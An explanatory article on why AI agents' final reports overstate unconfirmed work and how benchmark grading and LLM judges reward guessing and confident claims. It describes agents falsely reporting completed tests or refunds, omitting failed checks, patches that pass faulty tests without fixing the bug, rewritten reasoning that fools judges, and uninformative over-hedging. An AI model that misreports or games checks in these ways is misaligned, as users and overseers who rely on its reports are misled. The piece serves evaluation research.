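# When honest reports of uncertainty lower an AI agent's benchmark score

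## What an agent's final report claims

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In each turn of the loop, the model writes a command, a program runs it, and the output joins the text the model reads before writing the next command.

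The transcript is the full record of one run, including every tool call, result and message. At the end of the run, the agent writes a final report that tells the user what it did and found. A transcript can be as long as a book, but the final report is usually a few paragraphs, and many users read nothing else.

Agents often finish a task with something they could not check. They can tell the user so or report the work as done. Developers compare agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set method of grading. Disclosing what it could not check can lower an agent's score, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending largely on what the grader evaluates.

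### Three ways to grade a run

Coding benchmarks mostly rely on tests hidden from the agent, which are programs that run on its code after it finishes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a well-known example, SWE-benchVerified. The agent receives a GitHub issue, typically a bug report, from a popular Python project, and its solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others.

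When the task is to change something other than code, the grader can inspect the final state of the environment. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports at the end of its run that it has booked a flight. The grader ignores the report and checks the database for a reservation. tau2-bench and AppWorld also work this way. In tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and a run scores 1 if the final state matches the specification and 0 otherwise. In AppWorld, agents do errands in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, and unit tests check what changed.

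Some parts of an agent's work, such as a market survey or the tone of a reply to an angry customer, can't be checked with a test or a database lookup. For these, benchmark designers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the output or the transcript and scores it against written criteria. Judges are flexible, but their verdicts vary from one run to the next, and Anthropic advises developers to calibrate them against human graders. Many benchmarks combine methods, for example by checking the database to confirm that a refund was issued and using a judge to score the politeness of the reply.

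Hidden tests and state checks normally don't use the final report, so what the agent wrote in it doesn't affect whether the code passes. If a judge reads the report, however, its wording can affect the score.

### A repair the agent could not test

Suppose a company's software exports each day's payments to a file for its bank, and the export has started to drop refunds. A user asks an agent to fix it and run the integration test, which sends a trial file through a staging server, a private copy of the live system. The agent finds a likely cause and changes the code, but when it tries to run the test, the connection to the staging server times out on every attempt. From reading the code, the agent believes with probability 0.75 that the fix works. That the fix works is an unconfirmed result, meaning that the agent's own checks did not establish it, whether or not it is true.

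The agent could now send any of four reports:

- "Fixed and tested": it repaired the export and the integration test passes.
- "Fixed": the export works again. The message does not mention the test.
- "Changed but untested": it changed the refund filter, could not reach the staging server, did not run the integration test, and puts the chance that the fix works at about 75%.
- "I could not do this": it withdraws the change and hands in nothing. This is abstention.

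### Transcript, environment, world and frequency

People use several words, often interchangeably, for errors in an agent's final report. These words refer to different kinds of error, and an observer would have to look at different evidence to establish each one.

An agent overclaims when it reports work or certainty that its transcript does not support, so an observer needs only the transcript to detect it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, build a test suite on this comparison and point out that it requires no guess about the agent's intent and no verdict on the quality of the work. "Fixed and tested" is an overclaim as soon as the agent sends it, because no integration test ran.

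False success is a claim of completion when the final state of the environment shows that the task failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer about an updated reservation and a $686 refund when the database has no record of either. An honest failure is a failed run in which the agent says that it did not complete the task, for example by transferring the customer to a human.

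Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarization, it covered anything the source did not support. It is now used loosely for fluent text that is wrong about the world. The researchers propose that every use of the word assumes a reference world, and that a model hallucinates when it makes a claim that is false in that world. Suppose a model reads a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, is asked where Holmes lives, and answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who tests general knowledge would accept it as true.

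A false success is also a hallucination under so broad a definition, with the database as the reference world, and Advani allows that reading. For agents, the word is more useful if kept for false statements about the world outside the run. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found a clear instance in the logs of real programming sessions. An agent explained some missing output by asserting that a tool called Fractor prints no completion message in a dry run. The user then produced a dry run that contained the message, which showed that the agent was wrong about the tool, though it had not misreported its own work.

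An agent is miscalibrated when its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated agent gives fixes a 75% chance of working, about 75% of them work. If an agent gives a hundred fixes that chance and only fifty work, it is overconfident. Detecting this takes many reports, because a single fix given a 75% chance could work or fail whether or not the agent is well calibrated.

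Applied to the payment export, the definitions give this:

| Report | Compared with the transcript | If the fix works | If the fix does not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fixed and tested" | Overclaim: no test ran | Good work, false report | False success |
| "Fixed" | Overclaim: more certainty than the evidence allows | Good work, true but unsupported report | False success |
| "Changed but untested" | Supported | Good work, true report | Honest failure |
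| "I could not do this" | Omits a change that the agent made | Honest failure, and a good repair goes to waste | Honest failure, and no bad code reaches the user |

An untested fix that the agent reports as tested can still work. Suppose an agent handles a hundred such cases, gives each fix a well-calibrated 0.75 probability of working, and writes "fixed and tested" every time. All hundred reports are overclaims, but only about 25 are false successes, where the code doesn't work. An observer who checked only whether the code worked would catch those 25 and pass the other 75, even though the agent reported tests that it never ran.

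A false success can also occur without an overclaim. If the staging server had been up and the test had passed, "fixed and tested" would have been an accurate account of the run, even if the live export then failed on a currency that the test did not cover. Under the rules of *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, a failure on held-out cases that the builder never saw does not by itself count against what the builder reported about its own testing.

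Whether the work succeeded, whether the report is true and whether the stated confidence is right are therefore separate facts about a run, though they are easy to confuse. Liu and colleagues warn that a grader who breaks a text into checkable claims must not treat "X is likely true" as "X is true". If a fix fails and the grader has read "about 75% likely to work" as "works", the grader will mark an honest report as false.

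### Hard cases

When the fix works, "fixed" is a true statement, but the agent lacked the evidence for it. Researchers disagree about whether to count such claims. Smyth and colleagues and *AgentSWE* count a claim only if evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it. Nothing in the payment transcript contradicts "fixed", so it would not count under that standard. Yang and colleagues also count claims whose scope or certainty goes beyond the records, while noting that such a gap "does not by itself establish factual falsity". They still require an identifiable assertion that goes beyond the record, so a missing test is not enough on its own.

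The wider standard seems right for the payment export. The user asked for a test, and the transcript shows a changed file and a series of timeouts, but the agent said the export worked. Still, it is a close call, and the two standards will give different counts for the same set of reports.

The wider standard also needs a limit. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent reported that `npm install`, which installs JavaScript packages, had generated a lock file. The transcript showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards. An automatic detector flagged the claim, while the human annotators accepted it because the command normally creates that file. The annotators' judgment is better, because if every routine effect needed its own confirmation, hardly any report would be free of overclaims.

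If an agent prints the first line of a long source file and writes that it reviewed the file in full, that is by definition an overclaim. Smyth and colleagues would not record it as one, because they treat a file as "touched" once the agent's tools have returned a single line that appears in no other file. They chose this lenient rule on purpose, since an agent may legitimately solve a task by targeted search instead of reading everything. Their method therefore catches claims about files the agent never opened but misses claims about files it barely read, so their counts are better read as a minimum.

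An agent can also leave a gap unmentioned. "I changed the refund filter in the export code" is true, and the transcript supports it, but it leaves out the staging server. Smyth and colleagues sort reports on incomplete work into admissions, which disclose the gap, omissions, which leave it out, and explicit overclaims, which deny it. They class the last two as misleading. Whether an omission misleads depends on what the user asked for. This user asked for an integration test and will probably take a report without bad news to mean that the test went well. In the test suite, the agent is also asked to describe the scope of its review, so an agent that leaves out the gap has failed to answer a question.

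The opposite fault is a report with so many caveats that it tells the user nothing. An agent might write that the fix may work, that other causes remain possible, that environments differ, and that the user should review all changes carefully before deployment. All of this is true, but it would be equally true of any other fix. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) explains why even calibrated confidence can be uninformative in this way. A model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, meaning that its confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

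The difference matters a good deal to the user. If 75 of a hundred fixes work, an agent that writes "about 75%" on all of them is well calibrated. So is an agent that writes "95%" on sixty, of which 57 work, and "45%" on the other forty, of which 18 work. A user with time to check forty fixes would find about 10 of the 25 bad ones by picking at random from the first agent's fixes, and 22 by checking the forty that the second agent marked "45%".

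Yona and colleagues therefore ask for hedges that match the model's own uncertainty about each answer, which they call faithful uncertainty. When a model is sure but wrong, they call it an honest mistake. An agent can likewise be honest but miscalibrated. If it really assigns a 75% chance of success to fixes that work half the time, then "about 75%" is a sincere report of a bad estimate.

A useful caveat is specific. In another session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent started a plugin against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung at the next attempt. Their suggested rewrite keeps the real result (initialization took 19 milliseconds), names the mock client, and adds that startup in the real program still needs to be checked. "Changed but untested" has the same parts. It is shorter than the all-purpose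 disclaimer, and the user can see which test to run next. It also keeps a record of the work, which "I could not do this" omits. This is why Yang and colleagues warn against rewarding an agent merely for avoiding false claims, which it can do by leaving things out.

### Why the report carries so much weight

Users could find the timeouts by reading the transcript, but few will, because people delegate tasks to avoid following every step. Developers increasingly give an agent a job, do something else, and then use its report to decide what to inspect, accept or send back. Yang and colleagues observe that in vibe coding, where developers barely review the code, the report may be their main basis for accepting the work.

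Other agents depend on reports too, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and long tasks overflow it. Anthropic describes the usual remedies. The system may summarize the conversation and restart the model from the summary, or the agent may keep notes in a file and read them after a reset. A lead agent may also hand parts of the job to subagents. Each subagent can work through tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and return a summary that is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. The summary or notes at any of these steps can leave out the failed connection. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

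In the payment case, "fixed and tested" might go into the project notes. A second agent then reads the notes, sees no reason to repeat the integration test, and deploys the export. If the fix is bad, refunds keep disappearing while both the user and the second agent believe the problem is solved. A crash or a refusal would have drawn someone's attention, but a false success, as Advani points out, goes unnoticed until the damage accumulates downstream.

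## How pass-or-fail scoring treats an unconfirmed result

An agent's benchmark score doesn't reflect the harm that a false success causes downstream. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a correct result earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so a confident wrong answer earns the same as "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this is one reason language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Their paper, most of whose authors worked at OpenAI, is about answering questions. Agents also deliver work, so only part of the argument applies to them.

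### Why guessing beats abstaining

The formal argument rests on four premises:

- The grader gives every response either 0 or 1.
- Every abstention gets 0.
- At least one response that is not an abstention gets 1.
- The model knows all this but doesn't know which response is correct, so it can only assign each one a probability.

Under 0-or-1 grading, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever probabilities the model assigns. The expected score of a response is the probability that it is correct. At least one of the n possible answers must be correct, so their probabilities add up to at least 1, and at least one answer has a probability of 1/n or more. That answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores 0.

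OpenAI's 2025 blog post *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. The model has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it guesses September 10, and no chance if it admits that it doesn't know. Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty.

The premise that abstaining earns no credit doesn't hold for every benchmark. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The answer key lists "I don't know" as correct, so abstaining earns the point. The argument also doesn't show that any model works out its expected score before answering. Scores affect behavior through developers, who choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their benchmark results.

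### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on it. The last column here shows right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini, even though it answered more than three in four questions wrongly. When GPT-5-mini gave an answer, it was right about 43% of the time, against 21% for o4-mini. Subtracting a point for each error puts GPT-5-mini ahead by 51 points. Any deduction above about 0.08 points per error is enough to put it ahead, because o4-mini gave 56 more wrong answers per hundred questions but fewer than five more correct ones. With a full point deducted, though, both models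 score below 0, which is what a model that never answered would get.

GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first run came from leaving questions unanswered, and a second run makes it unlikely that o4-mini simply knew more. In that run, the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess when unsure. GPT-5-mini then left just 1.5% of the questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Pass-or-fail scoring counts this as an improvement over its first run, even though its additional answers, about 62 per hundred questions, included roughly 6 correct ones and 56 wrong ones.

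The same thing happened when the researchers tried to reduce errors in larger models. They had each model answer every question twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also lost accuracy, by 3 to 13 points. A developer who picked the version with the highest accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for all four models.

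### Ten influential benchmarks

To find out how common this kind of grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in June 2025. Two, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, rank models on collections of existing benchmarks. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, use their own tasks. Together they cover ten benchmarks, listed in a table in the 2025 preprint of their paper, *Why language models hallucinate*.

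Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They include multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two collections of mathematics problems, and IFEval, which checks whether a text obeys instructions such as "do not use any commas". They also include SWE-bench, where a patch either passes the tests or fails, so a wrong patch and an admission of uncertainty both score zero. Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error next to its accuracy score, but its main ranking is by accuracy.

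The exception is WildBench, in which an LLM judge rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, abstaining may lower the score. The rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. A judge that follows the rubric could rate a partly invented answer above an honest "I don't know".

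The survey is good evidence about the scores that attracted attention in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about agents, because SWE-bench is the only one of its ten benchmarks in which the model has to change something. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a better starting point for agents. It lists 17 agent benchmarks that major AI companies used or that won awards at conferences, and how each is graded. Eight run the agent's code against tests. Two measure the quality of a product, such as a machine-learning model's predictions, and OSWorld inspects the state of a computer after the agent has used it. Judging by the listed methods, the wording of the agent's final report doesn't affect the score in these eleven. The other six match the agent's text against a key, have a judge read it, or combine such methods with a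 state check.

### Withholding the work and flagging the doubt

When a model answers a trivia question, the answer and the report are the same text. An agent that repairs a payment export produces both changed code and a message about it, and hidden tests check only the code.

The reports "Fixed and tested", "Fixed" and "Changed but untested" all come with the same change to the refund filter, which works with probability 0.75, so each has an expected score of 0.75. "I could not do this" comes with no change, so the failing tests still fail and the agent gets 0.

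The dominance argument thus applies to agents that withhold their work, but not to agents that submit it with a warning. An agent trying to maximize its score on hidden tests has no reason to claim it ran a test that it didn't, or to admit the timeouts. Even weak pressure from another source can then determine what the agent tells the user.

Giving no credit for withheld work is sometimes a reasonable rule. The user with the broken export is better off with a flagged repair than with nothing, because a colleague can run the integration test later and discard the change if it fails. If the agent were instead about to send real payments to the bank, a 25% chance of error might be a good reason to stop. Under pass-or-fail scoring, stopping earns 0 in both cases, however much harm a mistake would do.

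Faulty tests give agents even more reason to submit an unconfirmed result. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed the tests without resolving the issue on 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One such task was to fix seaborn, a Python plotting library, which failed to fit curves to data with missing values. The only relevant test used data in which both columns had missing values in the same rows. An agent's patch passed this test by dropping the missing values from each column separately, which raises an error when one column has more of them than the other.

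### Where a caveat costs points

Some designs do take points from an agent for expressing doubt, or for the work of resolving it.

The simplest pass-or-fail formats accept only one definite answer. Suppose a user asks how many refunds an export dropped last month, and the agent believes with probability 0.75 that the answer is 17. If the grader compares the whole reply with the key, "17" has an expected score of 0.75, while "17, but I could not check the last two days" and "between 15 and 20" both score 0 even when 17 is right. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark designers to allow for redundant words, but they also count breaking a stated format as a real failure. That is reasonable if the agent can state its doubt elsewhere, but an agent that can submit only the answer field has to leave the doubt out.

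Some graders only search the reply for the correct string, so a caveat does no harm. But these graders can be far too lenient. If the answer is 17, a reply that lists every number from 1 to 100 passes, and so does "the number is not 17" unless the designer handles negation.

Rubrics that ask for a conclusion are harder to assess. If a judge has to decide whether a report "identifies the cause of the missing refunds", "the refund filter is the cause" clearly meets the criterion, but "probably the refund filter, though I could not rule out the currency table" may not. An agent that honestly reports its uncertainty therefore risks failing. The criterion itself creates that risk, and any preference the judge has for confident prose adds to it.

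An agent may also lose points by checking its work, because most benchmarks limit the length of a run and each check uses up part of that limit. Results on *WebArena-Pro*, a benchmark of website tasks, were reported at 50 steps. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified runs limited to 200 turns.

Suppose that checking the export properly carries a 10% chance that the agent runs out of steps and fails the task, and that when the fix is bad, a completed check leads to a successful repair one time in five. The expected score is 0.75 without the check and 0.9 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.72 with it. The agent does better by skipping the check, even though a completed check would tell the user much more about whether to trust the export, because the agent gets no credit for finding a fault unless it also repairs it. At these odds, checking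 raises the expected score only if completed checks lead to repairs for more than a third of bad fixes.

The largest losses come in long tasks. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) counts a task as a success only if the agent meets every item in the rubric, and missing one item also fails every item that depends on it. An agent that stops halfway to say it is unsure therefore scores 0, the same as an agent that never started.

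Suppose an agent working on 20-step tasks is sure of 95% of its steps and right about all of those, and its best guess on a doubtful step is right 80% of the time. If it stops at the first doubtful step, it finishes only the tasks in which no doubt arises, which is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If it always guesses and carries on, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and it completes 0.99^20, or about 82%, of the tasks correctly. Guessing therefore more than doubles the agent's score, even though it submits wrong work on 18% of tasks. Stopping leaves 64% of tasks unfinished but never produces wrong work.

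Partial credit narrows the gap between guessing and stopping but doesn't close it. Suppose a task has 20 steps, only step 11 is doubtful, and all the later steps depend on it. If a guess has an 80% chance of being right, all-or-nothing grading gives guessing an expected score of 0.8 and stopping a score of 0. If each completed step earns a twentieth of a point, stopping scores 0.5 and guessing has an expected score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The scoring method also changes real results a good deal. The strongest model in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes agents that operate a computer through its screen, scored 30.6 on OSWorld 2.0 when only complete success counted and 66.8 with partial credit.

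In most of these long tasks, the agent could also guess, carry on, and list the doubtful step in its final report. A grader that looks only at the end state doesn't lower the score for reporting that doubt. But it does penalize an agent that stops to ask before acting, as a careful employee often would before an irreversible step.

| How the grader works | Work withheld | Work handed over with a caveat |
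|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests on code (SWE-bench) | 0 | Same score as without the caveat |
| Check of the final state (OSWorld) | 0 if the task required a change | Same score as without the caveat |
| Comparison of the whole reply with a key | 0 | 0 if the caveat is part of the compared text |
| Search for the right string in the reply | 0 | Same score as without the caveat |
| Judge with a rubric (WildBench) | Low, but above 0 | Depends on the criteria and the judge |
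| Every item required (WebArena-Pro) | 0, even if the agent stops near the end | Depends on how the grader checks each item |

### Credit for doing nothing

*AgentAbstain* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act. It notes that most tests of tool use score whether the agent reaches the goal, and few reward it for stopping. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard is a partial exception because it includes cases where the agent should recognize that none of the available tools fits the request.

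Similarly, tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, included requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. But the grader checked only that the database was unchanged at the end and, in some tasks, that the agent's messages contained required text. In the many refusal tasks that required no text, an agent that did nothing passed, as did one that looked up the ticket, read the policy and explained the refusal.

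Zhu and colleagues measured the effect while auditing ten of the benchmarks on their list. They used the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether only an agent with the intended skill can solve a task, whether a passing grade means that the agent solved it, and whether the benchmark's makers report its weaknesses. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults on the first point, seven on the second, and all ten on the third.

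On tau-bench, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, passed 35% of the airline tasks. The agent that returned nothing also passed the same 38% every time it repeated the tasks. An agent that sent the customer the entire contents of the database passed 40% and 9.6%, respectively. On WebArena, an earlier benchmark of website tasks, the LLM judge accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was that the task could not be done.

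An honest agent can lose points for handing in nothing in the payment export, while an agent can gain points for changing nothing on these airline tasks, because the grader doesn't check why the agent left things as they were. Under these rules, an agent could falsely tell the customer "I have refunded your ticket", leave the database unchanged, and still get a perfect score, as long as the task required no text.

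Benchmark makers have repaired tau-bench several times since the audit, but most of the repairs address other problems. Princeton's HAL, a leaderboard for agents, warns on its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. HAL also offers *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only the other 26. *SABER* (2025) introduced corrected versions of the airline and retail tasks. Sierra, the company that makes the benchmark, said in *𝜏³-Bench* that it had adopted many outside corrections to expected actions and ambiguous instructions, and had tightened its evaluation criteria.

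The rule that let an agent pass by doing nothing is still partly in place. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares two releases of tau2-bench, from October 2025 and March 2026. In both, an airline run passes if the database ends up as expected and the agent has produced any required output. An empty run would therefore still pass a task that expects no database change and requires no output. The March release added statements for an LLM judge to check against the conversation, but only to 40 of the 114 retail tasks.

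Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found a more extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The SWE-bench tests don't grade the agent's report at all, but ComtradeBench's original scorer graded the agent's description of its submission and the submission's format, without comparing the records to the true ones. An empty file with tidy metadata and a neat log scored 0.648 out of 1. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file. The score dropped by 0.398 when the researchers submitted the correct records with a description that contradicted them.

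### Will better accuracy remove the problem?

Models that guess because they don't know the answer can guess less as they learn more and get better tools. OpenAI accepts that a model that is right almost every time on a simple test almost never hallucinates on it. An agent whose fixes work 99% of the time will also produce few false successes, however it words its reports.

Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions have no answer that a model could find, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. The preprint notes that its proof holds for any language model, including one with search tools, and that pass-or-fail grading still favors a guess whenever a search finds nothing. A more accurate agent loses more by abstaining. Withholding a fix lowers the agent's expected score by 0.75 points if the fix had a 0.75 chance of working, and by 0.95 points if it had a 0.95 chance.

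Benchmarks also get harder as agents improve. *NorthCUA Technical Report* gives its best model's completion rate on OSWorld-Verified as 88.6%, so guessing can add little to that model's score. On OSWorld 2.0, the highest rate of complete success in the report is 30.6%, which leaves many tasks in which an agent has to decide what to do about a doubtful step.

A further reason applies to agents and has little to do with what the model knows. The agent in the payment example couldn't run the integration test because the staging server was down. A more capable model might find the faulty filter faster and be 95% sure of its repair instead of 75%, but its connection would also time out. If it reported "Fixed and tested", that would be false in every run, including the 95% in which the export worked.

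## Graders that read the report and reward confidence

Unlike hidden tests, an LLM judge that reads the final report can score the same repair differently depending on how the agent describes it. Honesty lowers an agent's score if the judge would pass failed work because the agent claims success, or if it marks down good work because the agent admits a doubt. Several experiments with agents show judges accepting false claims of success, but the evidence that judges penalize doubt comes almost entirely from question answering.

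### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

Advani measured false success on tau2-bench and AppWorld. The tau2-bench data came from the benchmark's public leaderboard and covered 9,876 runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The final state was wrong in 1,730 of those runs.

A simple program sorted these failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "you're all set" counted as claims of completion. "I cannot", "unable to process", a transfer to a human and "shall I proceed" counted as honest failure. It marked messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, as ambiguous. Human labels for 200 of the runs matched the program's 91.5% of the time.

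| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The last three columns are shares of failed runs. False successes made up about 6% of all runs. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning text tended to include an explanation of why an action should have worked but no check that it had.

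In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state independently of the agent, which may be why false success is so rare there. But telecom is the only domain in the study where the customer can do this, it has just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from those in the other domains in many ways. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

The phrase search also doesn't distinguish invented actions from real but mistaken ones, so the 616 false successes on tau2-bench are not a count of fabrications. For example, if an agent cancels the wrong reservation and writes "your reservation has been cancelled", the run counts as a false success even though the transcript shows a cancellation.

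AppWorld agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so no phrase search is needed. The runs came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani kept only the two agent designs that ever wrote "fail", since the other two wrote "success" every time they finished. That left 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had written "success". The share was higher on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%). These rates aren't comparable with those from tau2-bench because the models and the selection of runs were different.

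### Five judges, five prompts

Advani then tested whether LLM judges could spot the false successes in a sample of about 300 tau2-bench runs, split roughly evenly between false successes, genuine successes and honest failures. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had to say whether the agent had completed the task, and how confident it was, under five conditions:

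- with the full transcript;
- without the agent's closing message;
- with a checklist of five things to verify first;
- with only the user's requests and the tool records;
- with an instruction to go through the run turn by turn.

The results are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge gets 1, random guessing gets 0.5, and a judge that always ranks the pair the wrong way round gets 0.

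The best combination of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, scored only 0.640. With the full transcript, GPT-4o and o3-mini scored 0.488 and 0.478, about the same as a coin toss. Four of the five judges scored higher without the closing message, although in a sample this small some of those gains could be due to chance. Giving Sonnet the benchmark's specification of the correct outcome along with the full transcript raised its score only from 0.576 to 0.632.

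A second comparison paired false successes with honest failures. AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30 for all 25 combinations, so in most pairs the judge gave the honest failure the higher failure score. Both runs in each pair had failed, so a judge that marks the honest failure as failed is right, and a perfect judge would mark both as failed and score about 0.5. Advani describes the judges as "systematically anti-correlated with truth" on this distinction, which is easy to misread as meaning that they were wrong to mark honest failures as failed.

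The judge's error is crediting false successes. Suppose a judge fails every honest failure with full confidence, fails half of the false successes just as confidently, and passes the other half. The two failure scores tie in half of the pairs, and the honest failure gets the higher one in the rest. A tie counts as half, so AUROC is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That is in the middle of the observed range, even though the judge graded every honest failure correctly.

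The same reasoning weakens the AppWorld half of the experiment, in which three judges scored at most 0.54. All 200 runs in that test had failed, so a judge that correctly failed every one of them could also score about 0.5. The tau2-bench comparison, which includes genuine successes, is much better evidence that judges miss false success.

Advani attributes the misses on tau2-bench to confident closing language. Three of the judges gave runs with completion phrases failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs with admissions of failure. In a small experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures, so that "I'm unable to process this refund" became an assurance that the refund had gone through, while the tool calls stayed the same. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 (24%) of the 45 runs that had originally contained an explicit admission.

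A false closing message alone can therefore change a verdict, but in about three-quarters of cases it didn't. Closing language also can't be the whole explanation, because the 0.18 to 0.30 range includes the prompts that hid the closing message or all of the agent's prose. Honest failures probably leave other visible signs, such as a transfer to a human in the tool records.

The transcripts did contain usable clues. A small classifier trained on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. If people reviewed the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. But half of the flagged runs would be false alarms, and the classifier's AUROC fell below 0.7 when it was transferred between airline and retail tasks.

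### The same actions with a different story

*Gaming the Judge* reports a larger experiment, in which researchers took 800 runs by web agents and rewrote the reasoning at each step, but left every action and screenshot unchanged. In one run, an agent looking for a hot spring package from March 30 clicked on March 31, and the judge failed it. When the rewritten reasoning said that the agent had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date, the judge passed it, even though the evidence of the wrong click was still there.

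*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine judges on two ways of rewriting an agent's reasoning. Inventing progress raised the share of failed runs that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V marked as successful by 20 to 30 percentage points. Making the reasoning sound more competent, without adding claims, had a smaller effect of 5 to 10 points. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 7.5 points to 3 for o4-mini and from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o.

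Tests on AlpacaEval 2.0, cited by Yang and colleagues, also suggest that confident prose achieves little by itself. In that benchmark, a judge picks the better of two replies to a request, and a fixed, persuasive reply with no information about the task won less than 1% of the time. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), the source of those tests, also reports a fixed reply that won 86.5% of the time, but its text was engineered to exploit the judge. An agent's false claim of success is harder to dismiss than empty persuasion because it names the right customer and the right refund, and follows a long record of real and often relevant actions.

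### What a caveat costs when the work is good

Measuring how many points an agent loses for an honest caveat would require keeping a successful run fixed and adding only the caveat, such as "I could not run the integration test," to its final report. No such experiment seems to exist for agents. Advani's rewrites instead replaced an admission of failure with a false claim, and *Gaming the Judge* measured how often judges pass failed runs when the reasoning sounds better.

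*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this for question answering by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers that humans had already marked right or wrong. The judge could see the reference answer and only had to say whether the reply was correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. For Llama 3 8B, acceptance fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. People were almost unaffected, judging plain answers with 87.3% accuracy and hedged ones with 87.0%.

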